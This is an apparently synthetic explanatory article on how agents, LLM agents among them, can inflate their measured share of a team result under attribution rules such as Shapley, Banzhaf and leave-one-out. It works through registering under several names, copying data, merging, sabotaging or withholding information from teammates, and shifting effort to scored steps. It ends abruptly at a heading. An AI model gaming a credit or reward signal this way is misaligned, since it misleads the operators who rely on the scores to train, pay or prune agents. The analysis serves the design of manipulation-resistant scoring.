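# How agents can manipulate their measured contribution to a team result

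## How team credit is scored and what an agent can change

A contribution score is a number giving one agent's share of a team's result. The agent may be a person, a firm, a data supplier or a piece of software. An attribution rule is the formula or procedure that turns the team's result into one score per agent. Game theorists have studied such rules since the 1950s, mostly assuming that agents don't change their behavior to affect their scores. But an agent that knows the rule can enter under several names, reduce what the team could achieve without it, or shift its effort to the work that counts towards the score. Each of these can raise its score without any gain to the team.

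### Why anyone divides a team result

Payment is the most obvious reason for agents to manipulate their contribution scores. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, study markets in which several providers supply training data for one machine-learning model and must share one payment. Access, reputation and licensing credit can depend on the same scores, and when they do, providers have reason to optimise their scores instead of the value of their data.

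Team credit is also scored in training. Many systems now combine several language-model agents, programs in which a large language model reads a task, writes messages and calls tools. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model towards behaviour that earns reward, but the reward usually arrives once, for the team's final output. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal and Tong, 2026) analyses the two simple ways of giving this reward to the agents. If every agent receives the full reward, training points in the right direction on average, but each agent's update also depends on the luck of all the others. If only the agent whose answer was used receives it, the average direction is wrong. For example, suppose a router, the component that picks which answer to use, picks agent 1's answer with probability 0.8. When both agents have the right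 answer, the team would lose nothing without agent 1, yet agent 1 receives 0.8 on average because the router picks it. In training with nine agents, a signal that measured contribution produced faster learning than shared reward. With three agents, the experiments did not show a difference between any of the signals.

Operators also use scores to decide which agents to keep. Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, list this pruning as a use of scores, along with diagnosing failures and comparing workflows. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents That Matter*, tested pruning on WorkBench, a benchmark of office tasks. Removing the agent they had scored as the best one to drop raised the success rate by 3.5 percentage points and cut the volume of text the models processed by 26.5%. On a harder web-research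 benchmark, even the first removal lowered performance.

### The rules, on one example

The team's result alone is not enough to score individual agents. The attribution rules this literature favours also need a team value function v, where v(S) is the result that a group S of agents would achieve. The full team N achieves v(N), and an empty group achieves 0. An agent's marginal contribution to a group is the rise in v when the agent joins it.

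Suppose two agents, A and B, write a program together, and v is the number of tests the program passes. A alone would pass 4, B alone would pass 6, and the two together pass 12, so v(A) = 4, v(B) = 6 and v(AB) = 12. The pair passes 2 more tests than the sum of their separate scores. The difficulty in dividing credit comes from those 2 tests, because neither agent would have passed them alone.

The leave-one-out score is the full team's result minus the team's result without the agent. A scores 12 − 6 = 6 and B scores 12 − 4 = 8. These scores add up to 14, more than the team's 12, because each includes both extra tests.

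The Shapley value averages an agent's marginal contribution over all orders in which the team could assemble. Suppose A alone produces 4, B alone produces 6, and together they produce 12. A adds 4 if it joins first and 6 if it joins second, so it scores 5. B adds 6 if it joins first and 8 if it joins second, so it scores 7. The two scores sum to the team's result of 12.

The Banzhaf value averages an agent's marginal contribution with equal weight over all groups of the other agents. With one other agent there are only two such groups, nobody and the other agent, so the result is again 5 and 7. With three agents, the two values can differ. Suppose three agents achieve 1 together and any smaller group achieves 0. Each agent adds 1 when it joins the other two and nothing when it joins any of the three smaller groups, so its Banzhaf value is 1/4 and the total is 3/4. Its Shapley value is 1/3,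 because it arrives last in a third of the orders. Banzhaf scores in this form are called "raw". They can be rescaled to sum to v(N), but this changes how they respond to manipulation, and Burnat and Davidson insist on labelling the two versions separately.

Equal division ignores everything except v(N) and the number of agents.

| Rule | A | B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 6 | 8 | 14 |
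| Shapley value | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Banzhaf value (raw) | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Equal division | 6 | 6 | 12 |

The first three rules are semivalues. A semivalue is any weighted average of an agent's marginal contributions in which the weights depend only on group size. *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* (Han, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2020) gives the formal definitions. Leave-one-out puts all the weight on the largest group. For n agents, the Banzhaf value puts 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ on every group, and the Shapley value puts s!(n−s−1)!/n! on each group of size s, which gives every group size the same total weight. The weights matter for manipulation because they determine which values of v are worth changing.

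The Shapley value is well regarded because of a theorem that Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953. *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value* (Basteck and Huettner, 2023) restates the theorem, which is that the Shapley value is the only rule that meets all four of the following conditions.

- Efficiency: the scores add up to exactly the team's result.
- Symmetry: two agents that would add the same amount to every group get the same score.
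- Null player: an agent that adds nothing to any group gets nothing.
- Additivity: if the team does two jobs, an agent's score for both is the sum of its scores for each.

Leave-one-out violates efficiency in the A and B example, and the raw Banzhaf value violates it in the three-agent example. Equal division violates the null-player condition, because B would get half the credit even if it contributed nothing. Basteck and Huettner consider additivity the hardest of the four conditions to defend as fair, and they replace it with conditions about manipulation.

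Even the Shapley value reduces an agent's contribution to one number, although that contribution can depend on which other agents are present. For example, A adds 4 on its own and 6 alongside B. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that one fixed number per agent can reproduce the result of every group only if the agents never interact. Any scoring rule for agents that do interact must therefore choose which groups to count and how much weight to give each.

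### Scoring teams of language-model agents

A real team runs once, which gives only v(N). Current methods for language-model teams differ mostly in how they obtain the other values of v.

The direct way to measure an agent's contribution is to rerun the team without it, which is called leave-one-out scoring. Lu and colleagues ran every possible group of agents in teams of four to six. Leave-one-out ranked agents much as the Shapley value did, with rank correlations of 0.66 to 0.82 (1 means the same order), at between a half and a twelfth of the cost. The two methods agreed less on WorkBench, where two agents held the same role. The team could spare either of them, so most leave-one-out scores fell to nearly zero and the correlation dropped to between 0.10 and 0.50. Removing an agent is also a crude test when that agent assigns the tasks, because the system may stop. Swapping in a different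 model keeps the system running, but it measures something else and spread the credit quite differently.

Computing the Shapley value over agents multiplies the reruns, because it needs a result for each of the 2ᴺ − 1 possible groups of N agents. *Market Regime Council for Dynamic Credit Assignment in Multi-Agent LLM Decision Systems* (2026) describes a trading system with three specialist agents, which needs seven portfolios in every period. Jiang and colleagues avoid the reruns by using a language model to trace which agent's content supports which part of the final output in a single run, then computing a Shapley value from that map. On a three-agent medical workflow, this used 85.7% fewer model calls and gave a ranking close to the exhaustive one.

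A language model can also judge each agent's contribution. *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh, 2025) uses the Shapley value to score agents that answer separately. When agents talk to each other, a language model scores them from the dialogue log. The scores then set how much weight each agent's answers carry in later rounds, and the agents never see them, "to prevent strategic gaming". *CANTANTE* (Zehle, 2026) has a judge compare several runs on the same question and give each agent a credit between −1 and +1, and explicitly assumes that the judge is not adversarial. Such judges may be inaccurate. Lu and colleagues asked a model to predict how a team would do without one of its agents, then compared the predictions with actual reruns. On PlanCraft, a planning benchmark set in Minecraft, the predictions were wrong in 30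 to 52% of cases. Most of the errors were predictions of success where the real team failed, and using a stronger model did not reliably fix the problem.

The finest-grained methods score single messages. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) resets a run to the moment before a message, substitutes other messages the same agent might have written, lets the rest of the team finish, and compares the outcomes. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) proposes a Shapley value for each agent, which a judge then divides among that agent's messages. The proposal is theoretical, with no experiments. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey, rates methods that re-execute the run as the closest approximation to a local marginal contribution. Other surveys show that there is still little research in this field. *Reinforcement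 Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) distinguishes eight levels of credit, from the whole team down to the token (a word or fragment of a word), and finds little work at the message level. Of the 69 papers in *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), 6 concern teams.

### What an agent can change

All of these methods use three inputs that an agent can tamper with: a list of agents, results for groups that did not actually do the job, and some record of the work.

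An agent can change the list of agents being scored. In a data market, the buyer sees accounts but not their owners, so one owner can make a false-name split, entering as several identities that divide its resources among them. It can also replicate, entering copies or near-copies of the same resource under several identities. Several agents can also merge by posing as one. Burnat and Davidson point out that Shapley's conditions hold for a fixed game, and an owner that adds an identity changes the game. In a game between A and B, if A enters as A1 and A2, the average runs over the arrival orders of three agents instead of two. Whether A profits depends on the weights in the rule and on how the pieces work together, so A must know the formula and its own resources. It needs only a rough idea of B and doesn't need to know the test set.

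A's leave-one-out score is 12 − v(B), so A can raise it by sabotaging B in a way that lowers the counterfactual value v(B) but leaves the team result at 12. To do this, A must know what B could do alone and where B depends on something A controls. The formula also matters because it determines how much a change in v(B) affects A's score.

Agents can also raise their measured contribution by misreporting, without harming anyone's work. Basteck and Huettner describe a company that buys search, display and email advertising and scores each service by the customers it brings in. The managers of search and email agree to credit email alone with 12 customers that the two services won jointly. If the number credited to email and display together also rises by 12, search and email's total Shapley value does not change. If that number stays the same, search and email gain 2 at display's expense. The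 misreporting benefits the two managers only when it changes how much an outsider appears to add.

Yang and colleagues argue that sabotage cannot raise an agent's own Shapley share, because it shrinks the total to be divided. This argument holds when the damage lowers the full team's result, but it does not cover damage that appears only when A is absent, which leaves the full team's total at 12.

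**The observed work.** An agent can move effort from unobserved steps to scored steps, the parts of the work that the attribution rule observes and rewards. In Zehle's system, the judge sees only an agent's last output, even if the agent acts several times in one run. A data provider can pick examples that suit the buyer's validation set, the held-out data on which the buyer measures the model. The choice of metric also leaves some work unscored. Lu and colleagues audited a medical team and found that changing the model behind its Specialist agent slightly lowered diagnostic accuracy but raised the ethical reasoning score by 0.06, so an audit of accuracy alone would have kept the original model. To exploit such gaps, an agent needs to know the test set, or at least which steps the scorer sees, while the formula hardly matters.

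Ebrahimi and colleagues keep the scores secret, so an agent gets no feedback on its attempts, but it can still work out from the public formula how to raise its score.

### Telling manipulation from noise

The manipulation gain is the manipulator's total score after the manipulation, across all its identities, divided by its honest score. If A has an honest Shapley value of 5 and ends up with 6, the gain is 1.2. A gain of 1 means the manipulation left the score unchanged, and a gain below 1 means it lowered the score. Burnat and Davidson also use the difference between the two scores, which is 1 in this example, and they define the ratio only for a positive honest score. This restriction matters in practice because a redundant agent has a leave-one-out score of zero and a harmful one can have a negative Shapley value.

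The ratio alone does not establish gaming. Suppose A works harder and the pair now passes 14 tests, but A and B would each pass as many alone as before. A adds 4 if it comes first and 8 if it comes second. Its Shapley value is therefore 6 and the ratio is again 1.2, but A earned the increase through honest work. Only v(N), the team's result, distinguishes the two cases. In gaming, it stays level or falls while the agent's score goes up.

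Scores also vary without any manipulation, because language models answer differently from one run to the next and a score based on a few reruns reflects that variation. Chen and colleagues sampled four alternative messages at one point in a two-agent run, finished the run four times from each, and split the reruns into halves. The rankings of the alternatives from the two halves had a correlation of only 0.64. Doubling the number of reruns halves the variance of this error. The error also makes manipulation harder, since an agent that tries a trick once can hardly tell a gain of 1.2 from luck.

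More reruns do not reduce bias in the credit scores. Deleting an agent's message changes the input of every agent that would have read it, and Chen and colleagues prove that this can shift all the credits at that point by the same amount, even when no agent is manipulating its score. A score that stays too high after a hundred reruns may therefore be caused by the scoring method. Evidence of gaming requires comparing the same agent's average score over many honest runs with its average over many dishonest runs, under the same scoring rule.

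## Entering under several names: when splitting pays

In the earlier example, agents A and B pass 4 and 6 tests alone and 12 together. A now registers as two agents, A1 and A2, and divides its work so that neither half runs without the other. A1 and A2 each pass 0 tests alone and 4 together, as A did. B and either half together pass 6, the same as B alone. All three together still pass 12.

The Shapley value now averages over six arrival orders instead of two. A1 adds nothing if it arrives before A2. If it arrives after A2, it adds 4 in the one order where B is still missing and 6 in each of the two orders where B is already there. Its average is (4 + 6 + 6)/6, or 2.67. A2 scores the same, so A's total rises from 5 to 5.33 and B's score drops from 7 to 6.67.

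The gain comes from the 2 tests that A and B pass only together. A gets full credit for the 4 tests its work passes alone, however many names it uses. Before the split, A and B were both indispensable to the 2 joint tests, so each got credit for one. After the split there are three indispensable parties, two of which are A, so A gets two thirds of the joint credit. If A split into k interdependent pieces, its total would be 4 + 2k/(k+1), which approaches 6 as k grows but never reaches it.

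| Rule | A, honest | A1 + A2 | Manipulation gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 6 | 12 | 2.00 |
| Equal division | 6 | 8 | 1.33 |
| Shapley value | 5 | 5.33 | 1.07 |
| Banzhaf value (raw) | 5 | 5 | 1.00 |

Leave-one-out does worst here. The team loses 6 tests without A1 and the same 6 without A2, so A collects them twice.

Under the raw Banzhaf value, A's total stays at 5, and any other split in two also leaves the total unchanged, however the halves interact. For any group T of the other agents, A1 can join T with or without A2 in it, and A2 can join T with or without A1. When these four marginal contributions are added, the values of T with only one of the halves cancel. The sum is twice A's old marginal contribution to T, but it is averaged over twice as many groups, so the total stays the same. The cancellation fails for three or more identities. B's raw Banzhaf value still drops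 from 7 to 6.5 because of A's split.

### No symmetric and efficient rule prevents it

Calculating A's new score required knowing what half of A can do, which the original v does not include. *Coalitional Games in Open Anonymous Environments* (Yokoo, Conitzer and colleagues) supplies this information by defining v over skills instead of agents, where a skill can be any resource. Each skill has one owner. The operator knows what every set of skills would produce but not who has which skills, so agents declare their own. An agent may hide some skills, spread them over several names, or pool them with another agent's under one name. It may not claim a skill it lacks, because the lie would be discovered when the team needed that skill.

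Suppose a job is worth 1 if skills a, b and c are all present and 0 otherwise. Agent 1 has a, and agent 2 has b and c. Neither achieves anything alone, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. If agent 2 registers twice, once with b and once with c, all three identities are needed and each gets 1/3, so agent 2's total rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

This example proves the impossibility theorem that no rule meeting Shapley's symmetry and efficiency conditions can always prevent agents from profiting by splitting. Such a rule has to give each agent 1/2 in the two-agent version and 1/3 in the three-agent version, so agent 2 raises its total share from 1/2 to 2/3 by splitting. The proof doesn't use Shapley's other conditions, so the theorem also covers equal division and every other symmetric and efficient rule.

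The rule gives two different scores for the same resources, depending on how many names their owner registers. One could argue that agent 2 deserves 2/3 because it holds two of the three necessary skills. That may be right, but then the score of 1/2 that it gets by registering honestly is wrong.

The theorem doesn't establish how large the gain is in ordinary games. It also doesn't exclude rules that give up efficiency, as the raw Banzhaf value does, or symmetry between agents, as scoring skills instead of identities does. Burnat and Davidson use the same three-identity example to show a narrower result, that an operator cannot both pay registered accounts their exact Shapley values and be safe from false names.

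Yokoo and colleagues also show that agents can gain by merging. Suppose the job instead needs a and either b or c, and a different agent owns each. The owner of a has a Shapley value of 2/3 and the other two have 1/6 each, because either can do the other's part. If the owners of b and c pose as one agent, the job needs both remaining agents, so each scores 1/2 and the pair's total rises from 1/3 to 1/2. Under the nucleolus, a rule that picks a division no group would want to leave whenever one exists, the pair's total rises from 0 to 1/2, because before the merger the owner of a needed only one of them. Conversely, if one agent holds both b and c and registers as two agents with one each, its total Shapley value falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

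In their last example, an agent gains by hiding a skill. To stop splitting and merging, the operator computes the Shapley value over skills and pays each agent for the skills it declares. In the same job, skill a earns 2/3 and skills b and c earn 1/6 each, so an agent holding b and c gets 1/3. If it never mentions c, the operator sees a job with two indispensable skills and pays it 1/2. This incentive to hide comes from computing scores over skills. When scores are computed over agents, hiding a skill cannot help as long as extra skills never hurt a team, because the agent's marginal contribution to every group falls or stays the same.

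### How the gain grows with the number of names

Suppose a team result needs all n agents, so its value is 1 if everyone is present and 0 otherwise. Each agent arrives last in 1/n of the possible orders, so its Shapley value is 1/n. If one agent splits into k identities, all of them indispensable, there are n + k − 1 identities, each with a Shapley value of 1/(n+k−1), and the agent's total is k/(n+k−1). Dividing this by the 1/n it would get without splitting gives the manipulation gain, nk/(n+k−1), which Burnat and Davidson derive.

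| | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, 2 agents | 1.33 | 1.50 | 1.82 |
| Shapley, 4 agents | 1.60 | 2.00 | 3.08 |
| Shapley, 10 agents | 1.82 | 2.50 | 5.26 |
| Raw Banzhaf, any number of agents | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.02 |

In a team of two, the gain can't reach 2, because the agent already had half the result. In a large team the gain comes close to k, because each new name earns almost a full share and dilutes the existing shares only slightly. The A and B example gave only 1.07 because most of what A and B produced needed no cooperation. Real data can come closer to the extreme case, and Burnat and Davidson mention a provider who owns both halves of a translation pair, or two rare classes that a model needs together.

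For other semivalues, the gain depends on the weight the rule puts on the largest group, because an indispensable identity adds something only when everyone else is already present. If an agent with one partner splits into k identities, its gain is k times that weight after the split, divided by the weight before it. Leave-one-out always puts a weight of 1 on the largest group, so the gain is k. The raw Banzhaf weight halves with each extra identity, so the gain is k/2ᵏ⁻¹, which is exactly 1 for two identities and less than 1 for more.

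The raw Banzhaf value protects the payer better than it protects the partner. If A, in a team of two, enters under three identities, its total falls from 1/2 to 3/8, while B's score falls from 1/2 to 1/8. An operator who then rescales the scores to add up to 1 gives A 3/4, the same as under Shapley.

The results so far assume that extra names carry no cost. Burnat and Davidson add a fixed cost per extra identity, so splitting benefits an agent only while the gain in score exceeds the total cost. Under Shapley, going from k to k + 1 identities in a team of n adds (n−1)/[(n+k−1)(n+k)] to the agent's score. In a team of two, the second name adds 0.167, the third 0.083 and the fourth 0.05. If the team's result is worth 1 and each extra name costs 0.06, the agent stops at three names. The gain from each further name shrinks toward zero, so any positive cost eventually stops the splitting.

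To prevent the second name, an operator would have to charge a fee per account of at least (n−1)/[n(n+1)] of the team's result in this game. But the operator can't tell which accounts are extra, so all n honest agents would pay the fee too. Together they would pay at least (n−1)/(n+1) of the result, which is a third for two agents and 82% for ten. A per-account fee might still work where honest agents need very few accounts and the result is mostly additive, as it was for A and B, where the second name earned A a third of a test out of 12.

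### Copying the same resource

Replication, entering copies instead of pieces, is tempting with data because copies are free. Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar (2019), in *A Marketplace for Data*, describe a market where two sellers, A and B, offer identical data. Either dataset alone gives the buyer's model its full accuracy, so the second adds nothing. The Shapley value therefore credits whichever dataset arrives first, averaged over all orders, and each seller gets 1/2. If A lists its data twice, one of A's copies arrives first in two thirds of the orders, so A gets 2/3 and B gets 1/3. The buyer's accuracy and total payment haven't changed, so A's extra 1/6 comes entirely from B.

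If one of n identical sellers lists k copies, that seller's share is k/(n+k−1). This is the same formula as for indispensable agents, except that here the first identity to arrive gets all the credit instead of the last. In both cases, an agent with more names has more chances of arriving at the right moment.

Agarwal and colleagues call a rule robust to replication up to a tolerance ε if a seller's total score, counting the original and all copies, exceeds its honest score by at most ε. In the two-seller market, the Shapley value is not robust for any ε below 1/2, because A can take almost everything by making enough copies.

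Copying can also reduce a seller's share. Suppose A's data is useful only together with B's, which is different. Each gets 1/2. If A lists its data twice, a buyer needs B's data and either copy of A's, as in the job that needs a and one of b and c. A's two listings earn 1/6 each, so A's total falls from 1/2 to 1/3. If A's data adds the same amount whoever else is present, copying changes nothing. A seller therefore gains from copying when rivals hold the same data and loses when its partners hold complementary data. The sellers in Agarwal and colleagues' model don't know what the buyers want to predict, so they would often have to guess which case they are in.

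The two-seller example also assumes that a copy does not affect the trained model. Burnat and Davidson point out that a learning algorithm may give ten copies of an example ten times the weight. In that case, copying can change the team's result as well as how that result is divided.

### When splitting loses

In the examples above, we assumed that the pieces needed each other or that they could replace each other. In a weighted voting game, the weights and the quota determine whether they do. Each agent has a weight, which may stand for votes, money or computing time. A group achieves 1 if its combined weight reaches the quota, and 0 otherwise. An agent that splits divides its weight among its identities.

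In *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games*, Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues (2011) give an example with three agents of weight 2, one of whom splits into two agents of weight 1. The paper rescales Banzhaf scores to sum to 1, so each agent starts with a score of 1/3.

| Quota | Shapley total after the split | Gain | Rescaled Banzhaf total after the split | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1/2 | 1.50 | 1/2 | 1.50 |
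| 5 | 1/6 | 0.50 | 1/4 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 1/3 | 1.00 | 1/3 | 1.00 |

At a quota of 6, the team needs all the weight, so both halves are indispensable and the split increases the agent's credit. At 5, the team needed all three agents before the split, because two of them reach only 4. After the split, the other two agents need only one of the halves, so either half can replace the other. A half earns credit only if it arrives third and the other half arrives last, which happens in 2 of the 24 orders for each half, or 4 in total. The agent's raw Banzhaf total is the same before and after the split at all three quotas, as it always is when an agent splits in two.

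Bachrach and Elkind (2008), in *Divide and Conquer*, had already proved limits on how much splitting in two can change an agent's Shapley score. In a game with n agents, the split can multiply the score by at most 2n/(n+1), which is always less than 2, or divide it by as much as (n+1)/2. With ten agents, the largest gain is a factor of 1.82 and the largest loss is a factor of 5.5. Both extremes occur when every agent has weight 2, with a quota of 2n for the largest gain and 2n − 1 for the largest loss. An agent that misjudges the quota by one unit can therefore get the worst outcome instead of the best.

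For the rescaled Banzhaf value, Aziz and colleagues prove that splitting in two can at most double an agent's score and can cut it by a factor of at most about n, though they don't know whether a loss that large ever happens. In the worst case they found, the agent could decide everything alone before it split. Suppose nineteen agents have a weight of 1, a twentieth has a weight of 40, and the quota is 30. The large agent scores 1. If it splits into 20 and 20, neither half reaches the quota alone, so the small agents can affect the result, and the two halves' combined score is only about 0.36.

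The same split can also lower an agent's share under Shapley and raise it under rescaled Banzhaf. With a quota of 5, one agent of weight 2 and four of weight 1, the large agent can split into two identities of weight 1. All six identities are then alike, so its two together get 1/3 under either rule. Before the split, the agent had 2/5 under Shapley and 5/17, or about 0.29, under rescaled Banzhaf.

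The number of identities matters as well. Aziz and colleagues illustrate this with the game [6; 5, 5], which has a quota of 6 and two agents of weight 5. Each agent needs the other, so each scores 1/2. If the second agent splits into five identities of weight 1, the first agent reaches the quota with any one of them. It gets the credit unless it arrives first, so it scores 5/6 and the five identities share 1/6. The paper gives the second agent's total as 2/3 after a split into two identities, but the correct total is 1/3. The two identities together weigh 5, which is below the quota, and either one is enough for the first agent, so the first agent gets the credit whenever it arrives second or third. Every whole-number split lowers the second agent's total in this game, and splitting into more identities lowers it further.

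Raising the quota far enough reverses the result. Suppose A and B can achieve nothing without each other, and A splits into k equal pieces, of which B needs at least m. In the arrival order, B is equally likely to have any number of pieces from 0 to k ahead of it. One of A's pieces gets the credit when fewer than m pieces precede B, so A's total is m/(k+1). Splitting beats the 1/2 that A would get under one name when m is more than half of k + 1. With five pieces, A scores 1/6 if B needs one piece, 1/2 if B needs three, and 5/6 if B needs all five. To decide whether to split, A therefore needs to know how much of its contribution B could do without.

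### How hard it is to find a profitable split

A bad split can lower a manipulator's measured contribution by more than a good one raises it, so the manipulator needs a way to tell them apart. Yokoo and colleagues suggested that this might be too hard to compute, and that the difficulty could deter manipulation. Aziz and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard for weighted voting under both Shapley and rescaled Banzhaf, even if the agent may only split into two equal parts. NP-hard means that nobody knows a method that solves every case in reasonable time, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

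The proof builds a game from a problem known to be hard, deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be divided into two sets with equal sums. For each number, the proof creates a large agent whose weight is eight times that number. It adds a helper of weight 1 and a manipulator of weight 2, and sets the quota 3 above half the total large weight. The large weights are all multiples of 8, so the manipulator can bring a group up to the quota only if the large agents in that group weigh exactly half the total large weight. If no such group exists, the manipulator scores 0 however it splits. If one exists, splitting into 1 and 1 raises its total score. Any method that could always tell whether a split raises the score could therefore solve the original problem.

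This protects an operator only against a manipulator who needs an answer in every possible game, including games with enormous and finely balanced weights. Aziz and colleagues show that an agent using a fixed number of identities can check every split in reasonable time when the weights are modest whole numbers. If only the agent's own weight is modest, it can estimate its score by sampling. No search is needed when the quota is so close to the total weight that the team needs everyone both before and after the split. In that case, an agent with the largest weight always gains by dividing it in half.

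They also tested splitting in random games with 5 to 24 agents, weights averaging 200 and a random quota. They tried every whole-number split into two and counted a split as profitable only if it raised the agent's share by more than 0.002. At every setting, more than 95.5% of the games had at least one profitable split under Shapley, and more than 92.5% did under rescaled Banzhaf. But fewer than 40% of all splits were profitable under Shapley, and fewer than 45% under Banzhaf. An agent in such games can therefore usually find a profitable split by searching, but not by picking one at random.

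So the remaining protection is the manipulator's lack of information. The search needs the quota and every other agent's weight, which the simulation provides. Aziz and colleagues also report how often a profitable split exists but not how much it earns, so many of the successes may be small. If the operator can find v only by rerunning the team, a manipulator would first have to learn what the other agents could do without each of its pieces, which is much more information than a list of weights.

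### Splitting a dataset

A data provider may be able to get by with much less information. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, study markets where the operator treats each provider's whole dataset as one player. They call a split of such a dataset across several registered firms a shell company attack, and they give a condition under which it pays on average. All the data comes from one source, so the expected performance of the trained model, U(s), depends only on the number s of examples. Splitting then raises the provider's expected total if

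U(s+3) − 3U(s+2) + 3U(s+1) − U(s) > 0.

For a learning curve with diminishing returns, this means each extra example helps less than the one before, and the drop in benefit gets smaller each time.

Suppose a model scores 0, 8, 12, 14 and 15 after zero to four batches of data, and A and B own two batches each. B adds 12 if it arrives first and 3 if it arrives after A, so B's Shapley value is 7.5, and so is A's. Now A registers each batch separately. B is equally likely to arrive after none, one or two of A's batches, and it adds 12, 6 or 3. B's average falls to 7 and A's total rises to 8, which is 1.07 times its earlier value. A gains because B adds only 6 in the new middle case, less than its average of 7.5 over the two old cases. Splitting pays for the same reason on any curve that satisfies Lee and colleagues' condition.

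B can do the same. If both providers register their batches separately, each of the four identities scores 3.75, so both providers are back at 7.5 but with twice as many accounts. Scoring single batches or examples from the start would also give each provider 7.5, without the extra accounts.

Diminishing returns alone do not make splitting pay. If the model scores 0, 5, 10, 14 and 16, successive batches add 5, 5, 4 and 2, so the benefit falls at an increasing rate. B adds 10, 9 or 6 depending on whether zero, one or two of A's batches came before, and the split cuts A's total from 8 to 7.67. The loss is larger if a model learns nothing from a single batch. With scores of 0, 0, 8, 12 and 14, splitting cuts A's total from 7 to 5.33, because one of A's batches is enough to make all of B's data useful.

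Lee and colleagues cite evidence that the performance of learning methods levels off as more data of the same kind comes in, which makes their condition plausible for such data. To judge whether splitting pays, a provider in such a market needs to know only the rough shape of the learning curve, which it can estimate by training on its own data. The condition is less informative for providers whose data differ in kind. If A's two batches cover two rare classes that the model needs together, a split can pay much more than 1.07. If either batch can substitute for the other, a split can lose even when the learning curve meets the condition.

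## Weakening the team that would exist without you

Splitting changes the list of agents that the rule scores. An agent can also keep one name and change what the others would achieve without it.

In the running example, A passes 4 tests alone, B passes 6 and the pair passes 12. Suppose A rewrites a module they both use so that most of B's code runs only when A's part is present. B alone now passes 2 tests, and A alone still passes 4. The rewrite also introduces a bug, so the pair passes 11 instead of 12.

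| Rule | A before | A after | Manipulation gain | B before | B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 6 | 9 | 1.50 | 8 | 7 |
| Shapley value | 5 | 6.5 | 1.30 | 7 | 4.5 |
| Equal division | 6 | 5.5 | 0.92 | 6 | 5.5 |

With two agents, A's Shapley value is (v(A) + v(AB) − v(B))/2. A therefore gains half a test of credit for each test it adds to the joint result or removes from B's solo result. The rewrite lowered v(B) by 4 and v(AB) by 1, so A's value rose by 1.5. A would still have gained if the joint result had dropped to 9, and would have broken even at 8. Leave-one-out has the same break-even point, but A's gains and losses are twice as large.

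Equal division doesn't depend on v(B), so under that rule the rewrite only lowers A's credit, by half a test. Mixing the two rules, with a fixed weight on the Shapley value and the rest on equal division, gives limited protection. In this example, the rewrite raises A's credit whenever the weight on the Shapley value exceeds one quarter. If A can weaken B without making the pair fail any more tests, doing so raises A's credit at any weight above zero.

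### Why the Shapley value rewards sabotage

In 1985 the economist H. Peyton Young proved that the Shapley value is the only symmetric and efficient rule that satisfies strong monotonicity. This means that an agent's score must not fall if its marginal contribution to every group rises or stays the same. Basteck and Huettner note that people often cite this property as a reason to use the Shapley value, because it deters agents from deliberately underperforming.

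That is right as long as an agent changes only its own work. If A slacks off, v(A) and v(AB) fall while v(B) stays at 6, so A's marginal contributions fall and so does its score. But a marginal contribution is a difference, and A can raise it by lowering the number the operator subtracts. After the rewrite, A still adds 4 to an empty team and now adds 9 to B instead of 6. Under strong monotonicity, the rule then cannot lower A's score, even though the team passes one fewer test.

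The effect grows with team size. For ten agents, the Shapley value gives each group size a tenth of the weight. If an agent makes an improvement that shows up only when all ten work together, its score rises by a tenth of the team's gain. If it instead lowers the result of every group without it by one test, its score rises by 0.9 tests. Honest work that adds one test to every group containing the agent raises its score slightly more, by a full test, but an agent may find it easier to damage a shared tool than to improve its own work that broadly.

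### Substitutes, secrets and tools

The most direct target is an agent that could do the manipulator's job. In the earlier job that needs skill a and either b or c, the owners of b and c have Shapley values of 1/6 each. If the owner of b disables the owner of c, the owners of a and b both become indispensable and score 1/2 each. The owner of b has tripled its score, and the team's result is still 1. The owner of a drops from 2/3 to 1/2, although nobody interfered with its work, because it now has only one possible partner. Contestants in a tournament have a similar motive to hurt a rival, and so do parties that train a model together and share the credit.

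Partial damage to a teammate can also raise an agent's measured contribution. *Attacking Power Indices by Manipulating Player Reliability* (2019) studies networks whose nodes each work only with some probability. For a ring-shaped network, it shows that an attacker can lower one node's Shapley value by changing only how reliable other nodes are. Reversing those changes would raise the node's value. In the three-skill job, suppose the owner of a always works, and the owners of b and c each work 90% of the time. The owner of b then has an expected Shapley value of 0.18. If it cuts the reliability of c's owner to 60%, its own value rises to 0.27. The team's chance of success falls only from 99% to 96%, because the team needs c only when b fails.

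Withholding information lowers v(B) without damaging anything. Suppose A works out how to configure the test environment and keeps the notes to itself. B could pass 6 tests alone with the notes but passes only 2 without them. The pair still passes 12, so A's Shapley value is 7 instead of 5. This is harder to detect than sabotage because nobody saw B pass 6 tests, so there is no drop to investigate. *Management Entrenchment* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1989) gives the examples of a secretary who designs a filing system that nobody else can figure out and a plant manager who hides the details of operations from headquarters.

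An agent can also choose a specialty because it makes the agent hard to replace. This doesn't lower the baseline if the choice affects only the agent's own skills. If A learns a rare programming language and B's abilities stay the same, A's leave-one-out score rises only if the team passes more tests. But if A persuades the team to write the program in the rare language, B alone may pass only 2 tests, and the pair may pass 11 instead of the 12 they would have passed in a common language. These are the same scores as after the sabotage, although A may sincerely prefer the rare language.

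### What "immune" means

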